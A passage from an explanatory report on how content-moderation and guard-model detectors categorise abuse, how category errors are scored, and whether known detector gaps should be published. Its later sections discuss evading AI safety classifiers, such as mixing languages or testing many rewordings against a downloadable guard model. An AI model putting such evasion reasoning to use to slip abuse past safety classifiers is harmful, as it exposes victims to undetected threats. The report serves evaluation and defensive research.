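*m*(*A*(*x*)) = *B*(*x*).

Suppose the first taxonomy has a single category for threats, while the second separates physical violence from blackmail. "I'll break your jaw" and the threat to send the pictures have the same label in the first taxonomy but need different labels in the second. If the table converts threats to only one of the new categories, it mislabels one of the messages. If it converts them to both, each message gets an extra label. No table that converts whole categories can get both messages right, even if every original label is correct.

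### What depends on the category

Platforms respond differently to different kinds of abuse. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Users who express suicidal intent get crisis hotline details instead. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

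A message such as "Tonight I end this, and he'll finally be sorry" could indicate either self-harm or violence. If the detector mislabels a threat of violence as self-harm, the person in danger may get no protection. If it mislabels a suicidal message as violence, the user may be banned or visited by the police. OpenAI does refer some cases to law enforcement, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes an appeals process for enforcement decisions, but an appeal can more easily restore an account than undo the harm of a police visit.

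The category can also determine whether anyone looks at a report. The Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a case of this in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). An Instagram user had reported an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure, choosing pornography as the reason. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it, and later closed the user's appeal in the same way. Meta told the Board that this could happen to any report unless it was about child sexual abuse material or Meta's technology detected a high likelihood of a violation. A report that someone is blackmailing a child with nude pictures could therefore lose the exemption for child sexual abuse material if it were filed as fraud.

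After the Board took up the case, Meta removed the image for bullying and harassment. An Indian organisation that helps victims of sexual violence told the Board that it had never reported such an image under that category, and had instead used those for nudity, child exploitation and adult sexual exploitation.

A later decision, the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, shows how three policies can treat one post differently. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted a video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Another user said that it was AI-generated and imitated a friend without her consent. Meta's automated system had picked out the video a day after it appeared, and two users had reported it for pornography, but no human reviewed it until the Board intervened. Meta then considered these policies:

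| Policy | Role of consent | Meta's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Irrelevant | Show the video only to adults |
| Adult sexual exploitation | Removal requires a sign that the person did not consent | No violation, but a report from the woman herself would have led to removal |
| Bullying and harassment (sexualised edited images) | Meta assumes that the image is unwanted | No violation, because this policy has a narrower definition of "nearly nude" |

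The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as adult sexual exploitation, reasoning that AI-generated impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default. The woman had already closed her account, which made it hard for her to file the report that Meta's rule relied on. Experts told the Board that general reporting categories such as "nudity" and "harassment" often lead to inconsistent outcomes, and the Board recommended a separate category for sexualised AI impersonation.

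### How taxonomies disagree

To compare LionGuard 2 with other detectors on public benchmarks, Tan and colleagues converted every taxonomy into LionGuard 2's six categories: hateful, insults, sexual, violence, self-harm and misconduct. Their tables list 13 categories each for Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots, has 45 categories. SimpleSafetyTests, a smaller benchmark of the same kind, covers five areas of harm.

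The conversions do not always agree with one another. The table pairs categories from detectors with similar ones from benchmarks.

| Subject | Detector's category | Converted to | Benchmark's category | Converted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | OpenAI: harassment/threatening | Violence | SORRY-Bench: threatening words | Misconduct |
| Violent crime | Llama Guard 3: violent crimes | Violence and misconduct | SORRY-Bench: violent crimes | Misconduct |
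| Child sexual abuse | OpenAI: sexual/minors | Sexual | SimpleSafetyTests: child abuse | Misconduct |
| Personal information | Llama Guard 3: privacy | None | SORRY-Bench: personal identifiable information | None |

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write the threat about the pictures. If OpenAI's service labels the request "harassment/threatening" and SORRY-Bench labels it "threatening words", the two labels mean essentially the same thing, but the conversion turns one into violence and the other into misconduct. Misconduct fits LionGuard 2's own labelling policy, which limits violence to physical harm. The row on child sexual abuse has the same problem. Llama Guard 3's category for child sexual exploitation converts to both sexual content and misconduct, so Llama Guard 3 would match the benchmark's label and OpenAI's service would not, even though both had recognised the abuse.

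These disagreements affect scores for individual categories. Tan and colleagues' main results only count whether a detector called an item unsafe, so they don't depend on whether it was labelled violence or misconduct. They are affected when a category has no counterpart in LionGuard 2, because Tan and colleagues did not count predictions in such categories. Llama Guard 3's categories for privacy, elections, intellectual property and specialised advice have no counterpart, and neither do about a third of SORRY-Bench's categories, including medical advice and the promotion of conspiracy theories. If Llama Guard 3 flagged the threat only as a breach of privacy, the comparison would treat it as a miss.

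LionGuard 2 cannot lose points in this way, because the six categories come from its own taxonomy. Markov and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared their classifier with Google's Perspective. Their classifier did better on data labelled with OpenAI's taxonomy, while Perspective did better on four of the five categories in a dataset from Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective. They took this as evidence that training and evaluation should use matching taxonomies, though familiarity with the style of the data may also have helped each system.

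Some differences between taxonomies are deliberate. LionGuard 2's policy takes its list of protected traits from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which include race, religion, age and disability but not sexuality, so it classes an attack on gay people as an insult. A common academic definition of hate speech includes attacks based on sexual orientation. A detector trained under that definition would label the same attack as hate, and the label would be correct under that definition.

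At least one choice in the conversion tables also conflicts with LionGuard 2's policy. The policy treats negative stereotypes about protected groups as hateful, but Tan and colleagues converted SORRY-Bench's category for promoting social stereotypes to insults.

### Different names for the same crime

Victims classify abuse differently from the services they report it to. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) studied reports to BitcoinAbuse, a website where people reported Bitcoin addresses used by criminals. Users described what had happened and chose one of six categories. The researchers created their own taxonomy of 19 types, labelled the descriptions from 43,693 reports, and compared their labels with the users' choices.

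Users reported threats to release sexual material, which the researchers call sextortion, under several categories. Of the reports filed under "Sextortion", 97.4% described it, as did 92% of those under "Blackmail-Scam", a category broad enough to include it. About a fifth of these were filed before the website offered "Sextortion" as an option. Under "Ransomware", 75% of the reports were spam and 22% described sextortion, so sextortion made up nearly nine in ten of the genuine ones. The researchers suspect that some users chose the first option on the list.

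The exact percentages may not hold for the whole website. Most of the labelled descriptions came from large groups of nearly identical texts, and many of these groups were copies of a single sextortion e-mail, so the labelled sample probably overrepresents sextortion. Even so, counting only the reports under "Sextortion" would have missed thousands of cases, and counting the "Ransomware" reports would have measured mostly spam and sextortion. Earlier studies had relied on user-selected categories to estimate how common each crime was and how much money it earned.

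Services can also distort their statistics by merging categories. The Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, puts all cryptocurrency cases on its Scam Tracker website into one category. In its 2023 annual report, it combined this category with investment scams because it believed that most cryptocurrency cases were investment scams. Gomez and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,319 of these cases by their descriptions and found that only half were investment scams. The average reported loss was $19,382 for the investment scams and $13,297 for all the cases. None of the 104 people who reported sextortion recorded a loss. The merged figures do not show these differences, which matter to anyone deciding which victims to warn and about what.

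### Whether there is a right category

Some researchers doubt that certain items have a correct category. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) points out that definitions of abuse overlap and that platforms' rules often depend on what the author meant. For example, Instagram may allow a hateful statement if the person sharing it clearly intends to challenge it. The text alone often does not reveal this intent. One widely available classifier flagged a threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes, which most readers would take as a figure of speech. The threat about the pictures could likewise be a joke between friends who both know that no pictures exist.

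Annotators often have no more information than the detector. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 datasets of online abuse and found that 20 mentioned intent in their instructions to annotators, while only 15 gave annotators context, such as the rest of the conversation. If annotators are asked about intent but see only a single message, their labels are partly guesses, and a detector that disagrees with a guess has not clearly made an error.

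One reply is that a written policy can settle the answer for a stated purpose, because annotators then have to decide whether the message meets a definition, which is easier than discovering what the sender wanted. Markov and colleagues made their categories as mutually exclusive as they could and held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases. LionGuard 2's policy includes rules for breaking ties. If a message is both insulting and hateful, annotators first check whether the hateful part targets a protected trait and label the message an insult only if it does not. Damage to property without a threat to people counts as misconduct instead of violence.

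Stating the purpose also removes some apparent disagreements. A platform choosing a reviewer for the threat could label it intimate-image abuse, while an agency studying how criminals obtain money could label it extortion. Each label is correct for its purpose.

A policy can only settle questions its authors foresaw. Gomez and colleagues' language model often misclassified investment scams as advance-fee scams, in which the criminal demands a fee for a service that never comes. Investment scams often involve fees too, but only after the victim has deposited money and tries to withdraw the supposed profits. The researchers' definition of an advance-fee scam did not mention this difference in timing. LionGuard 2's policy has a similar weakness, and better wording could repair both policies. Annotators must assign every category that applies, but LionGuard 2's policy also reserves misconduct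 for behaviour that the other five categories do not cover. Since the threat mentions nude pictures, one annotator might label it both sexual and misconduct, and another only sexual.

High agreement among annotators does not prove that a policy has resolved the difficult cases. Tan and colleagues used three language models to label their training data and discarded any text on which the models did not reach a consensus. This improved the classifier's scores, but it probably also removed many of the ambiguous messages. Wang and colleagues note that giving annotators more context can lower agreement, because annotators interpret the additional information differently.

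Better wording cannot supply facts that are missing from the item, such as whether a person consented. A policy can set an assumption for reviewers, which makes their labels more consistent, but any assumption will be wrong in some cases. In its 2024 decision, the Oversight Board considered asking Meta to presume that all intimate images were non-consensual unless there was evidence of consent, but rejected the idea because Meta would have removed too many permitted images. It instead recommended treating signs of AI generation or manipulation as evidence that consent was missing, and accepted that Meta would occasionally remove an image made with consent.

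A taxonomy with several levels lets annotators avoid some of these guesses. In Gomez and colleagues' taxonomy, sextortion is a type of extortion, and annotators choose the broader category when a description does not support the narrower one. They did so when a victim had apparently copied only part of a threatening e-mail and left out the sexual part. The researchers' language model also lost detail when it labelled Bitcoin addresses. Of 314 addresses already labelled in another database, 104 were sextortion there but only extortion according to the model. "Extortion" is correct in such cases, but a platform that sends only sextortion reports to specialist reviewers would send these victims' reports to the wrong team.

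## How category errors are measured

To measure category errors, an evaluator has to accept one taxonomy and one set of labels as correct, then count the cases where the detector's labels differ. A confusion matrix holds these counts, with a row for each correct category and a column for each category the detector assigned.

### One confusion matrix

Suppose a benchmark contains 900 messages of harassment and 100 about self-harm. A detector flags all 1,000, so its recall as a general alarm is 100%. It sorts them like this:

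| Correct category | Labelled harassment | Labelled self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The detector assigned the right category to 880 + 40 = 920 messages, an accuracy of 92%. Labelling every message as harassment would have given 90%. For self-harm, recall is 40% (40 of 100), precision is 67% (40 of 60) and F1 is 50%. For harassment, F1 is 96%.

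Macro-F1 and micro-F1 are two common ways to average F1 across categories. Macro-F1 gives each category equal weight, so here it is the mean of 50% and 96%, or 73%. Micro-F1 calculates a single F1 from the combined counts of correct and incorrect labels in all categories, so large categories influence it most. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when, as here, every item has exactly one correct label and one assigned label.

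| Score | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Recall as a general alarm | 100% | All 80 category errors |
| Accuracy and micro-F1 | 92% | 60 of the 80 errors affect the smaller category |
| Macro-F1 | 73% | Which category is weak, and whether its recall or its precision is low |
| Self-harm recall | 40% | 20 harassment messages went to the self-harm team |

Accuracy also depends on the mix of messages. If the benchmark had 500 messages of each kind and the detector kept the same recall for each, its accuracy would be 69%.

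A real matrix needs an extra row for harmless items and an extra column for items the detector did not flag. Without that column, a category score can leave out the worst failures, which are the harmful items the detector missed. Suppose another detector flags 50 of the 100 self-harm messages and labels 40 of those correctly. Its category accuracy on flagged self-harm messages is 80%, twice the first detector's, yet both detectors send 40 of the 100 messages to the right team. They need different repairs because the first mislabels 60 messages, while the second misses 50 and mislabels 10.

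### Items with several labels

A single row cannot hold a message that is both harassment and intimate-image abuse. Evaluators can instead compare sets of labels. Let *Y*ᵢ be the correct labels of item *i* and *P*ᵢ the labels that the detector assigned. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, define coverage as the average, over all abusive items, of

|*Y*ᵢ ∩ *P*ᵢ| / |*Y*ᵢ|,

which is the share of an item's correct labels that the detector found. If it labels the message only as harassment, coverage for that message is one half.

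Coverage does not penalise extra labels. GMP has 12 labels, and a system that assigned all of them to every abusive text and none to harmless ones would have 100% coverage. Its micro-F1 would be about 28%, because most of its labels would be wrong. Micro-F1 and macro-F1 still work with several labels per item if the evaluator counts each label separately.

The benchmark has 1,400 texts, 980 of them abusive, and 81% of the abusive texts have at least two labels. Dong and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1, which pools all labels, of 0.79, but a macro-F1, which weights every category equally, of 0.54. Dong and colleagues conclude that models recognise common violations, such as insults, and overlook rarer ones in the same text. DeepSeek-v3.1 found 86% of the correct labels on average when it answered directly, but only 63% when it reasoned at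 length first.

The labels may account for part of the gap between the two averages. Among eight models with published scores for both, the gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.26 and was no smaller for the strongest models. Difficult or doubtful labels in the rare categories could produce this pattern. A committee of three language models labelled the texts, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed. Two committee members, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were also among the strongest models in the test, and agreeing with their own earlier judgements would have raised their scores. Many of the texts are also artificial, because the researchers had another model merge simpler texts on related topics to produce texts with several violations.

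In a separate task by Dong and colleagues, whether a message should be flagged depends on its category. Their rules for an e-sports chat permit ordinary insults but forbid insults about gender, so a model that mistakes the first for the second will flag a permitted message. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.51 under these rules and 0.72 under rules for shopping reviews. The researchers suggest that models react to offensive words instead of applying the rules. The share of forbidden items probably also affects precision. The shopping rules forbid all insults, the most common violation in the data, so a model with the same error rates would have higher precision under those rules.

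### Nested categories

In a taxonomy with several levels, an item that belongs to a narrow category also belongs to every broader category above it. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to create extra training examples for a guard model. Evaluators can apply the same rule to scoring by adding the broader categories to both the correct label and the detector's label before comparing them.

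Suppose extortion includes sextortion and ransom demands, while fraud includes investment scams. If the correct label for a message is sextortion, that label expands to {extortion, sextortion}.

| Detector's label | Expanded label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sextortion | Extortion, sextortion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extortion | Extortion | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Ransom demand | Extortion, ransom demand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
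| Investment scam | Fraud, investment scam | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy would count every row except the top one as equally wrong. Partial credit separates imprecise answers from badly mistaken ones, but the amount of credit depends on how the taxonomy groups categories. Placing extortion and fraud under a new "financial crime" heading would raise the investment scam label's score from 0 to 0.33 without any change to the detector. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting ordinary scores separately for each level, such as recall for extortion as a whole and recall for sextortion.

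### Errors of unequal cost

None of these scores considers what happens to the misfiled message. Let *n*ₐᵦ be the number of items of category *a* that the detector assigned to *b*, and let *c*ₐᵦ be the cost of that mistake, with no cost for a correct label. For *N* items, the average cost is

(1 / *N*) × Σ *c*ₐᵦ *n*ₐᵦ.

A second detector might label 80 of the 100 self-harm messages correctly but mislabel 140 harassment messages as self-harm. Its accuracy would be 84% and its macro-F1 70%, both lower than those of the detector in the matrix. But if mislabeling a self-harm message is ten times as harmful as mislabeling a harassment message, the first detector's errors have a weighted total of 60 × 10 + 20 = 620, and the second's have a total of 20 × 10 + 140 = 340. The second detector has the lower total whenever mislabeling a self-harm message is more than three times as harmful.

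In July 2026, Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, applied the same idea to missed abuse and false alarms. If a share π of items is harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the average cost is

*R* = (1 − π) × (false positive rate) + πλ × (miss rate).

Hu compared language models on seven public benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B had a false positive rate of 9.8% and missed 54.1% of harmful items, while Qwen2.5-32B had a false positive rate of 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If 5% of items are harmful and both kinds of error are weighted equally, *R* is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false positive, *R* is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen, which makes Qwen the better choice.

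OLMo's lower cost in the equal-cost case does not make it useful. A system that never flagged anything would miss every harmful item but raise no false alarms, for a cost of 0.05. Cost comparisons should therefore always include such a system as a baseline. Platforms also judge the cost ratio differently, so publishing the full confusion matrix is more useful than publishing one weighted score, because each platform can apply its own costs.

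### What tests by category find

Most published results by category give the share of items in each correct category that the detector flagged, under any label. These results can show which kinds of abuse a detector misses, but not which kinds it flags under the wrong category. In the worked example, harassment and self-harm would both score 100%.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method on a large scale. They collected more than 150 policy documents from companies, regulators and professional bodies, extracted over 400 risk categories, and had language models write more than 100,000 test items. For each item that broke a rule, they generated a similar one that followed it. They tested 19 guard models. On items based on Instagram's rules, average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

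The test is balanced, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.67. The average guard model scored only slightly higher on hate speech and far lower on identity misrepresentation, where its F1 was 0.273. Precision on the social media items averaged 0.70. At that precision, an F1 of 0.273 implies a recall of about 17%, so the guard models probably missed most of the impersonation. Many of them may have no category for it, in which case the low score reflects a coverage gap.

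Results for successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard show how an average can hide a decline. Between versions 1 and 4, average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. On items based on the European Union's AI Act, F1 fell from 0.478 in version 2 to 0.053 in version 4. A service that upgraded because of the higher Instagram average could get worse detection elsewhere.

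Hu also connects missed abuse with narrow taxonomies. On six of the seven benchmarks, ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers 14 types. All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general language models' average, so a buyer who looked only at false alarms would have preferred the guard models.

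Narrow coverage may not explain all of ShieldGemma's misses. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems, including the smaller ShieldGemma-2B, on 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. ShieldGemma-2B flagged only 3% of the hate speech and 4% of the sexual content, though both are standard subjects for a guard model. The table gives the percentage of requests flagged in seven of the categories.

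| Category | Average of 24 systems | Qwen3Guard-8B | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism, false credentials and spam | 66 | 88 | 82 | 47 |
| Hate speech | 73 | 85 | 64 | 76 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 74 | 93 | 95 | 38 |
| Privacy | 76 | 93 | 93 | 46 |
| Self-harm | 78 | 91 | 67 | 87 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 91 | 100 | 99 | 88 |
| Harm to minors | 91 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
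| All 11 categories | 82 | 95 | 90 | 74 |

GPT-5.2 beat OpenAI's moderation service by about 15 points overall but trailed it by about 21 on self-harm. A support forum that chose by the overall score would get the weaker detector for its most important category. The wording of the test may have contributed to the self-harm gap. GPT-5.2 received only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not, and it may not have classified a suicidal person's question as harmful. When Waibl and colleagues tested it on harmful replies rather than prompts, it flagged 95% of those about self-harm.

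They define a blind spot as a category in which a system scores at least 20 points below its overall score. They found 30 among nearly 500 combinations of system, category and type of test. Nineteen were in two categories, one covering fraud and manipulation and the other plagiarism, false credentials and spam. This again suggests that developers leave the same subjects out of their policies or training data.

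The categories differ in difficulty, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons between systems. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not write any requests about harm to minors and used more generated ones instead. All 24 systems did worse on the researchers' handwritten requests than on requests from existing datasets. The high scores for harm to minors may therefore be partly due to how the team collected the examples.

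### Choices that raise category scores

Evaluators can raise a category score without improving the detector, most simply by merging categories. Combining harassment and self-harm into "harm to people" in the worked example would eliminate all 80 category errors and raise accuracy to 100%.

Evaluators may want to merge categories in this way because the categories in real taxonomies overlap. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations with 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. Violence and threat are separate categories, as are harassment and hate, and an item may have several labels. Annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Merging violence with threat would remove many reasonable disagreements, and it would do no harm on a platform that treats both in the same way. But if threats go to a specialist team, the platform needs to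 know how well the detector distinguishes threats from violence, which the merged score doesn't measure.

Coarse categories can also make detection worse. Ghosh and colleagues found that their guard model separated safe from unsafe items better when its instructions listed the finer categories as well as the core ones. One of the outside benchmarks contained many cases of phishing, malware and unauthorised advice, which the core categories did not mention. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that a service needs the category to tell users why it blocked a request.

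The rule for combining labels also affects the measured category errors. AEGIS2.0 used three language models to label AI replies. It took a majority vote on whether each reply was safe, but kept every category label that any of the models proposed. Suppose one model proposed violence, another threat and another harassment. A detector would need to find only one of these labels under a scoring rule that accepts any match, but all three under a rule that measures coverage.

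Discarding disputed items has a similar effect to merging categories. Suppose the annotators disagree about 100 of the 1,000 messages in the worked example, and the detector misfiles 50 of those. Removing all 100 raises accuracy from 92% to almost 97%. The smaller benchmark has more reliable labels, but it leaves out the messages most likely to be misfiled on a live service.

Leaving borderline requests out of a test can also make a strict setting appear to flag nothing harmless. When Waibl and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard-8B's "controversial" label as harmful, the model flagged 94.9% of harmful requests and none of the 300 harmless ones. When they counted that label as safe, it flagged 82.3% of harmful requests. Their test had no borderline requests, so it could not measure how many harmless ones of that kind the stricter setting would block.

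### Testing one category against its neighbour

A detector can do well on an ordinary benchmark by recognising abuse in general. Calvi and colleagues designed a test that also requires it to tell similar categories apart. Their guard model, Shieldstral, answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it describes deliberate physical harm. For each category in the test, a language model wrote some texts that belong to it and others that belong only to a sibling category, meaning another one under the same heading. For example, a text about an assault and one about a kidnapping might both come with the question about physical harm. Both texts are abusive, but the correct answer is yes for the assault and no for the kidnapping.

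The researchers also tried to prevent the model from succeeding by memorising its training categories. They designed a separate taxonomy for the test. At the lowest level, the training taxonomy has 73 categories and the test taxonomy has 52, and none match one to one. For example, the training taxonomy divides sexual content partly by how explicit it is, while the test taxonomy separates consensual material from assault and harassment. Different language models generated the training and test texts.

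Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, and the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 94.1%. Published results for a separate validation set imply that "yes" was the correct answer for about 63% of items, so always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 77%. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public datasets scored 61.1% on that set, well below this baseline. Adding generated pairs of neighbouring categories to the training data raised the score to 84.4%, and combining several versions of the model raised it to 88.7%.

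The gain from 61.1% to 84.4% overstates the improvement in telling categories apart, because some of it came from answering yes more often. Recall rose from 46% to 95%, while precision fell from 91% to 76%. The combined model balanced the two better, but judging by its scores, it still answered yes to about one in eight texts that belonged only to the sibling category.

This test is stricter than a count of flagged items, but some of its features could inflate the model's score. The researchers used similar methods to generate the training and test pairs, so Shieldstral had been trained on this kind of task even though the categories were new. They discarded texts when another language model disagreed with the label. They also designed the lowest-level categories not to overlap, so the test leaves out items like the threat to share private pictures, which can belong to several categories.

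### How many items a category needs

Even a well-designed category score can be mostly noise if the category has few items. For a recall *r* measured on *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*).

This approximation works badly for very small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. The table uses Wilson's method, which handles both cases better. Waibl and colleagues also use this method.

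| Items in the category | 95% interval when the detector finds 80% | Lower end of the interval when it finds all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 72% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 93% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% | 99% |

With ten items, a detector that finds eight could have a true recall of 50% or well over 90%. Even a detector that finds all ten could miss more than a quarter of such abuse. In the worked example, the self-harm recall of 40% comes from 100 messages and has an interval of 31% to 50%. The same limits apply to recall by demographic group.

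To find how many items a category needs for a margin of error *e*, rearrange the formula:

*n* = 3.84 × *r*(1 − *r*) / *e*².

Estimating a recall near 80% takes about 60 items for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and about 250 for a margin of 5. If recall is nearer 50%, the figures are about 100 and 380. An evaluator comparing two detectors needs about 900 items for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 80% and 85%, though fewer may be enough if both detectors label the same items.

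Few benchmarks have this many items in their rare categories. GMP's rarest label, drug abuse, applies to 34 texts, so a recall of 50% on that label would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Waibl and colleagues used 100 requests per category, which gives a margin of up to about 10 points. That is small enough to detect large blind spots but too large to rank similar systems.

The lowest-scoring category also tends to look worse than it is. If a detector had a true recall of 85% in each of 11 categories, with 100 items in each, its lowest score would average about 79% by chance alone. Evaluators can correct for this effect, a reverse winner's curse, by retesting that category on new items.

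The number of items in a dataset can be misleading when many are variations on the same text. One of the jailbreak datasets that Waibl and colleagues used has 8,233 harmful prompts, all built from ten basic requests. They estimate that this similarity makes the variance of a score about 53 times as large as it would be if the prompts were independent. The dataset therefore provides about as much information as 155 independent prompts.

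Random samples rarely contain enough independent examples of rare abuse. Self-harm appears in 0.04% of OpenAI's prompts, so an evaluator would have to label about 625,000 random prompts to find 250 cases. Searching for likely cases requires less labeling but biases the sample, as it did in the hate speech datasets.

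## Why security evaluation expects known gaps to be published

An evaluator who measures a detector category by category will usually find weaknesses that the developer cannot fix immediately. Suppose a detector catches 90% of blackmail threats in English but only 40% of those that mix English and Hindi. This is a known gap, a weakness that the developer or an evaluator has found but that has not yet been fixed. Publishing it would warn the platforms that use the detector, but it would also show blackmailers that they can avoid detection more often by mixing the two languages.

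People who evaluate security systems generally favour publication. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who rely on a detector need to know where it fails, so that they can add other protection.
2. Determined abusers find the gaps without help.
3. Publication leads developers to repair gaps and lets buyers compare detectors.
4. Developers who decide for themselves what to report will report too little.

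Developers and evaluators should therefore publish known gaps. This does not settle how much detail to publish or when, which is what much of the dispute is about.

### What users can do with a known failure

Developers detect new child abuse images in two main ways, as François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Some train a classifier on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, so that they don't have to possess illegal material. The combined method can miss a picture that doesn't show the child's face. A platform that knows this can send such pictures to human reviewers. But François and colleagues write that buyers typically can't even find out which method a product uses. In their experience, organisations often give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate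 them.

A hypothetical purchase shows why the missing information matters. A platform's detector finds 95% of abuse images with a visible face and 20% of the rest. Four in five images show a face, so its overall recall is 80%. The platform can afford one more detector, and both products on offer also have a recall of 80%. One has the same weakness as the existing detector, and adding it would raise recall to about 87%. The other finds 76% of the images with a face and 96% of the rest, and adding it would raise recall to about 98%. Both figures assume that the detectors err independently within each group. The platform could not identify the better product from overall recall alone.

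None of this strictly requires publication, because a developer could inform its customers in confidence. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises a 2004 article by the law professor Peter Swire, secrecy suits an army because it can verify who its defenders are and order them to adopt better defences. Disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users and no way to reach only the friendly ones.

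A company that sells a detector to three large platforms, much like the army, knows its users and can warn them confidentially. The developer of a guard model that anyone can download doesn't know who its users are, so it can warn them only by warning everybody. Confidential notices also don't reach people who are still choosing a detector.

### What abusers can find out for themselves

The claim that abusers find gaps without help comes from military ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, proposed six principles for secure telegraph systems, which Petitcolas (2023) lists in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Security should depend only on the key, which the users can change. Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography a mathematical theory in 1949, likewise assumed that "the enemy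 knows the system".

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a malicious file altered to pass a malware detector. They want evaluators to assume that attackers know how a defence works, and to design new attacks for each defence. Random tests are a poor substitute for these attacks. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

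Kerckhoffs' principle does not settle whether developers of abuse detectors should publish known gaps. It is a rule for designing systems, and a designer can follow it without publishing anything. Detectors also have no key, which is what makes the principle workable for ciphers. A cipher's users are still safe if an enemy learns how it works, and they can choose a new key if he learns the current one. If a blackmailer learns that a detector misses text mixing Hindi and English, he can exploit the gap until the developer has collected new examples and retrained the detector.

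Carlini and colleagues generally allow a defender to keep a secret only if the defender can replace it easily and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws anew for each input can meet both conditions. A known gap usually meets neither, since closing it takes retraining and blackmailers can discover it by seeing which messages arrive. Because a detector has no key, publishing its gaps is more dangerous than it would be for a cipher, but keeping them secret is also poor long-term protection.

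Secrecy can still delay attackers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding how a well-built system works may make it harder to attack, and they object mainly to relying on secrecy. François and colleagues likewise argue that platforms should build several layers of protection so that one weakness does not expose everything.

Secrecy protects a detector for longer when abusers learn less from each attempt. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of his theory, compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but his companions see him fall and walk around it. The camera can film many trespassers without any of them learning where it is. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the 2004 version of the model has a variable,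 *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. A detector that blocks a threat at once is like the pit, because the sender can see that the message failed, while one that silently alerts a reviewer is more like the camera.

The attacker's access to the program also matters. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied, as Aitel (2004) quotes in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, that this objection fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker cannot keep using it.

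Each is right about a different kind of detector. Suppose 1% of rewordings of a threat get past a detector. Someone who has downloaded a guard model can try 500 rewordings on their own computer, with a 99% chance of finding one that works. On a platform that closes an account after three flagged messages, they have a 3% chance of success in three attempts before they need a new account. The premise that abusers need no help is strong for detectors that anyone can run, but weaker for those that a platform runs silently and enforces with account bans.

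### Whether publication leads to repair

In the late 1980s and 1990s, people who found software flaws described them on e-mail lists such as Bugtraq and in online magazines. Hall and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes everything about an attack. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the developer privately and publishes only after the developer has had time to fix the flaw. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 guides vendors on receiving such reports and informing their users.

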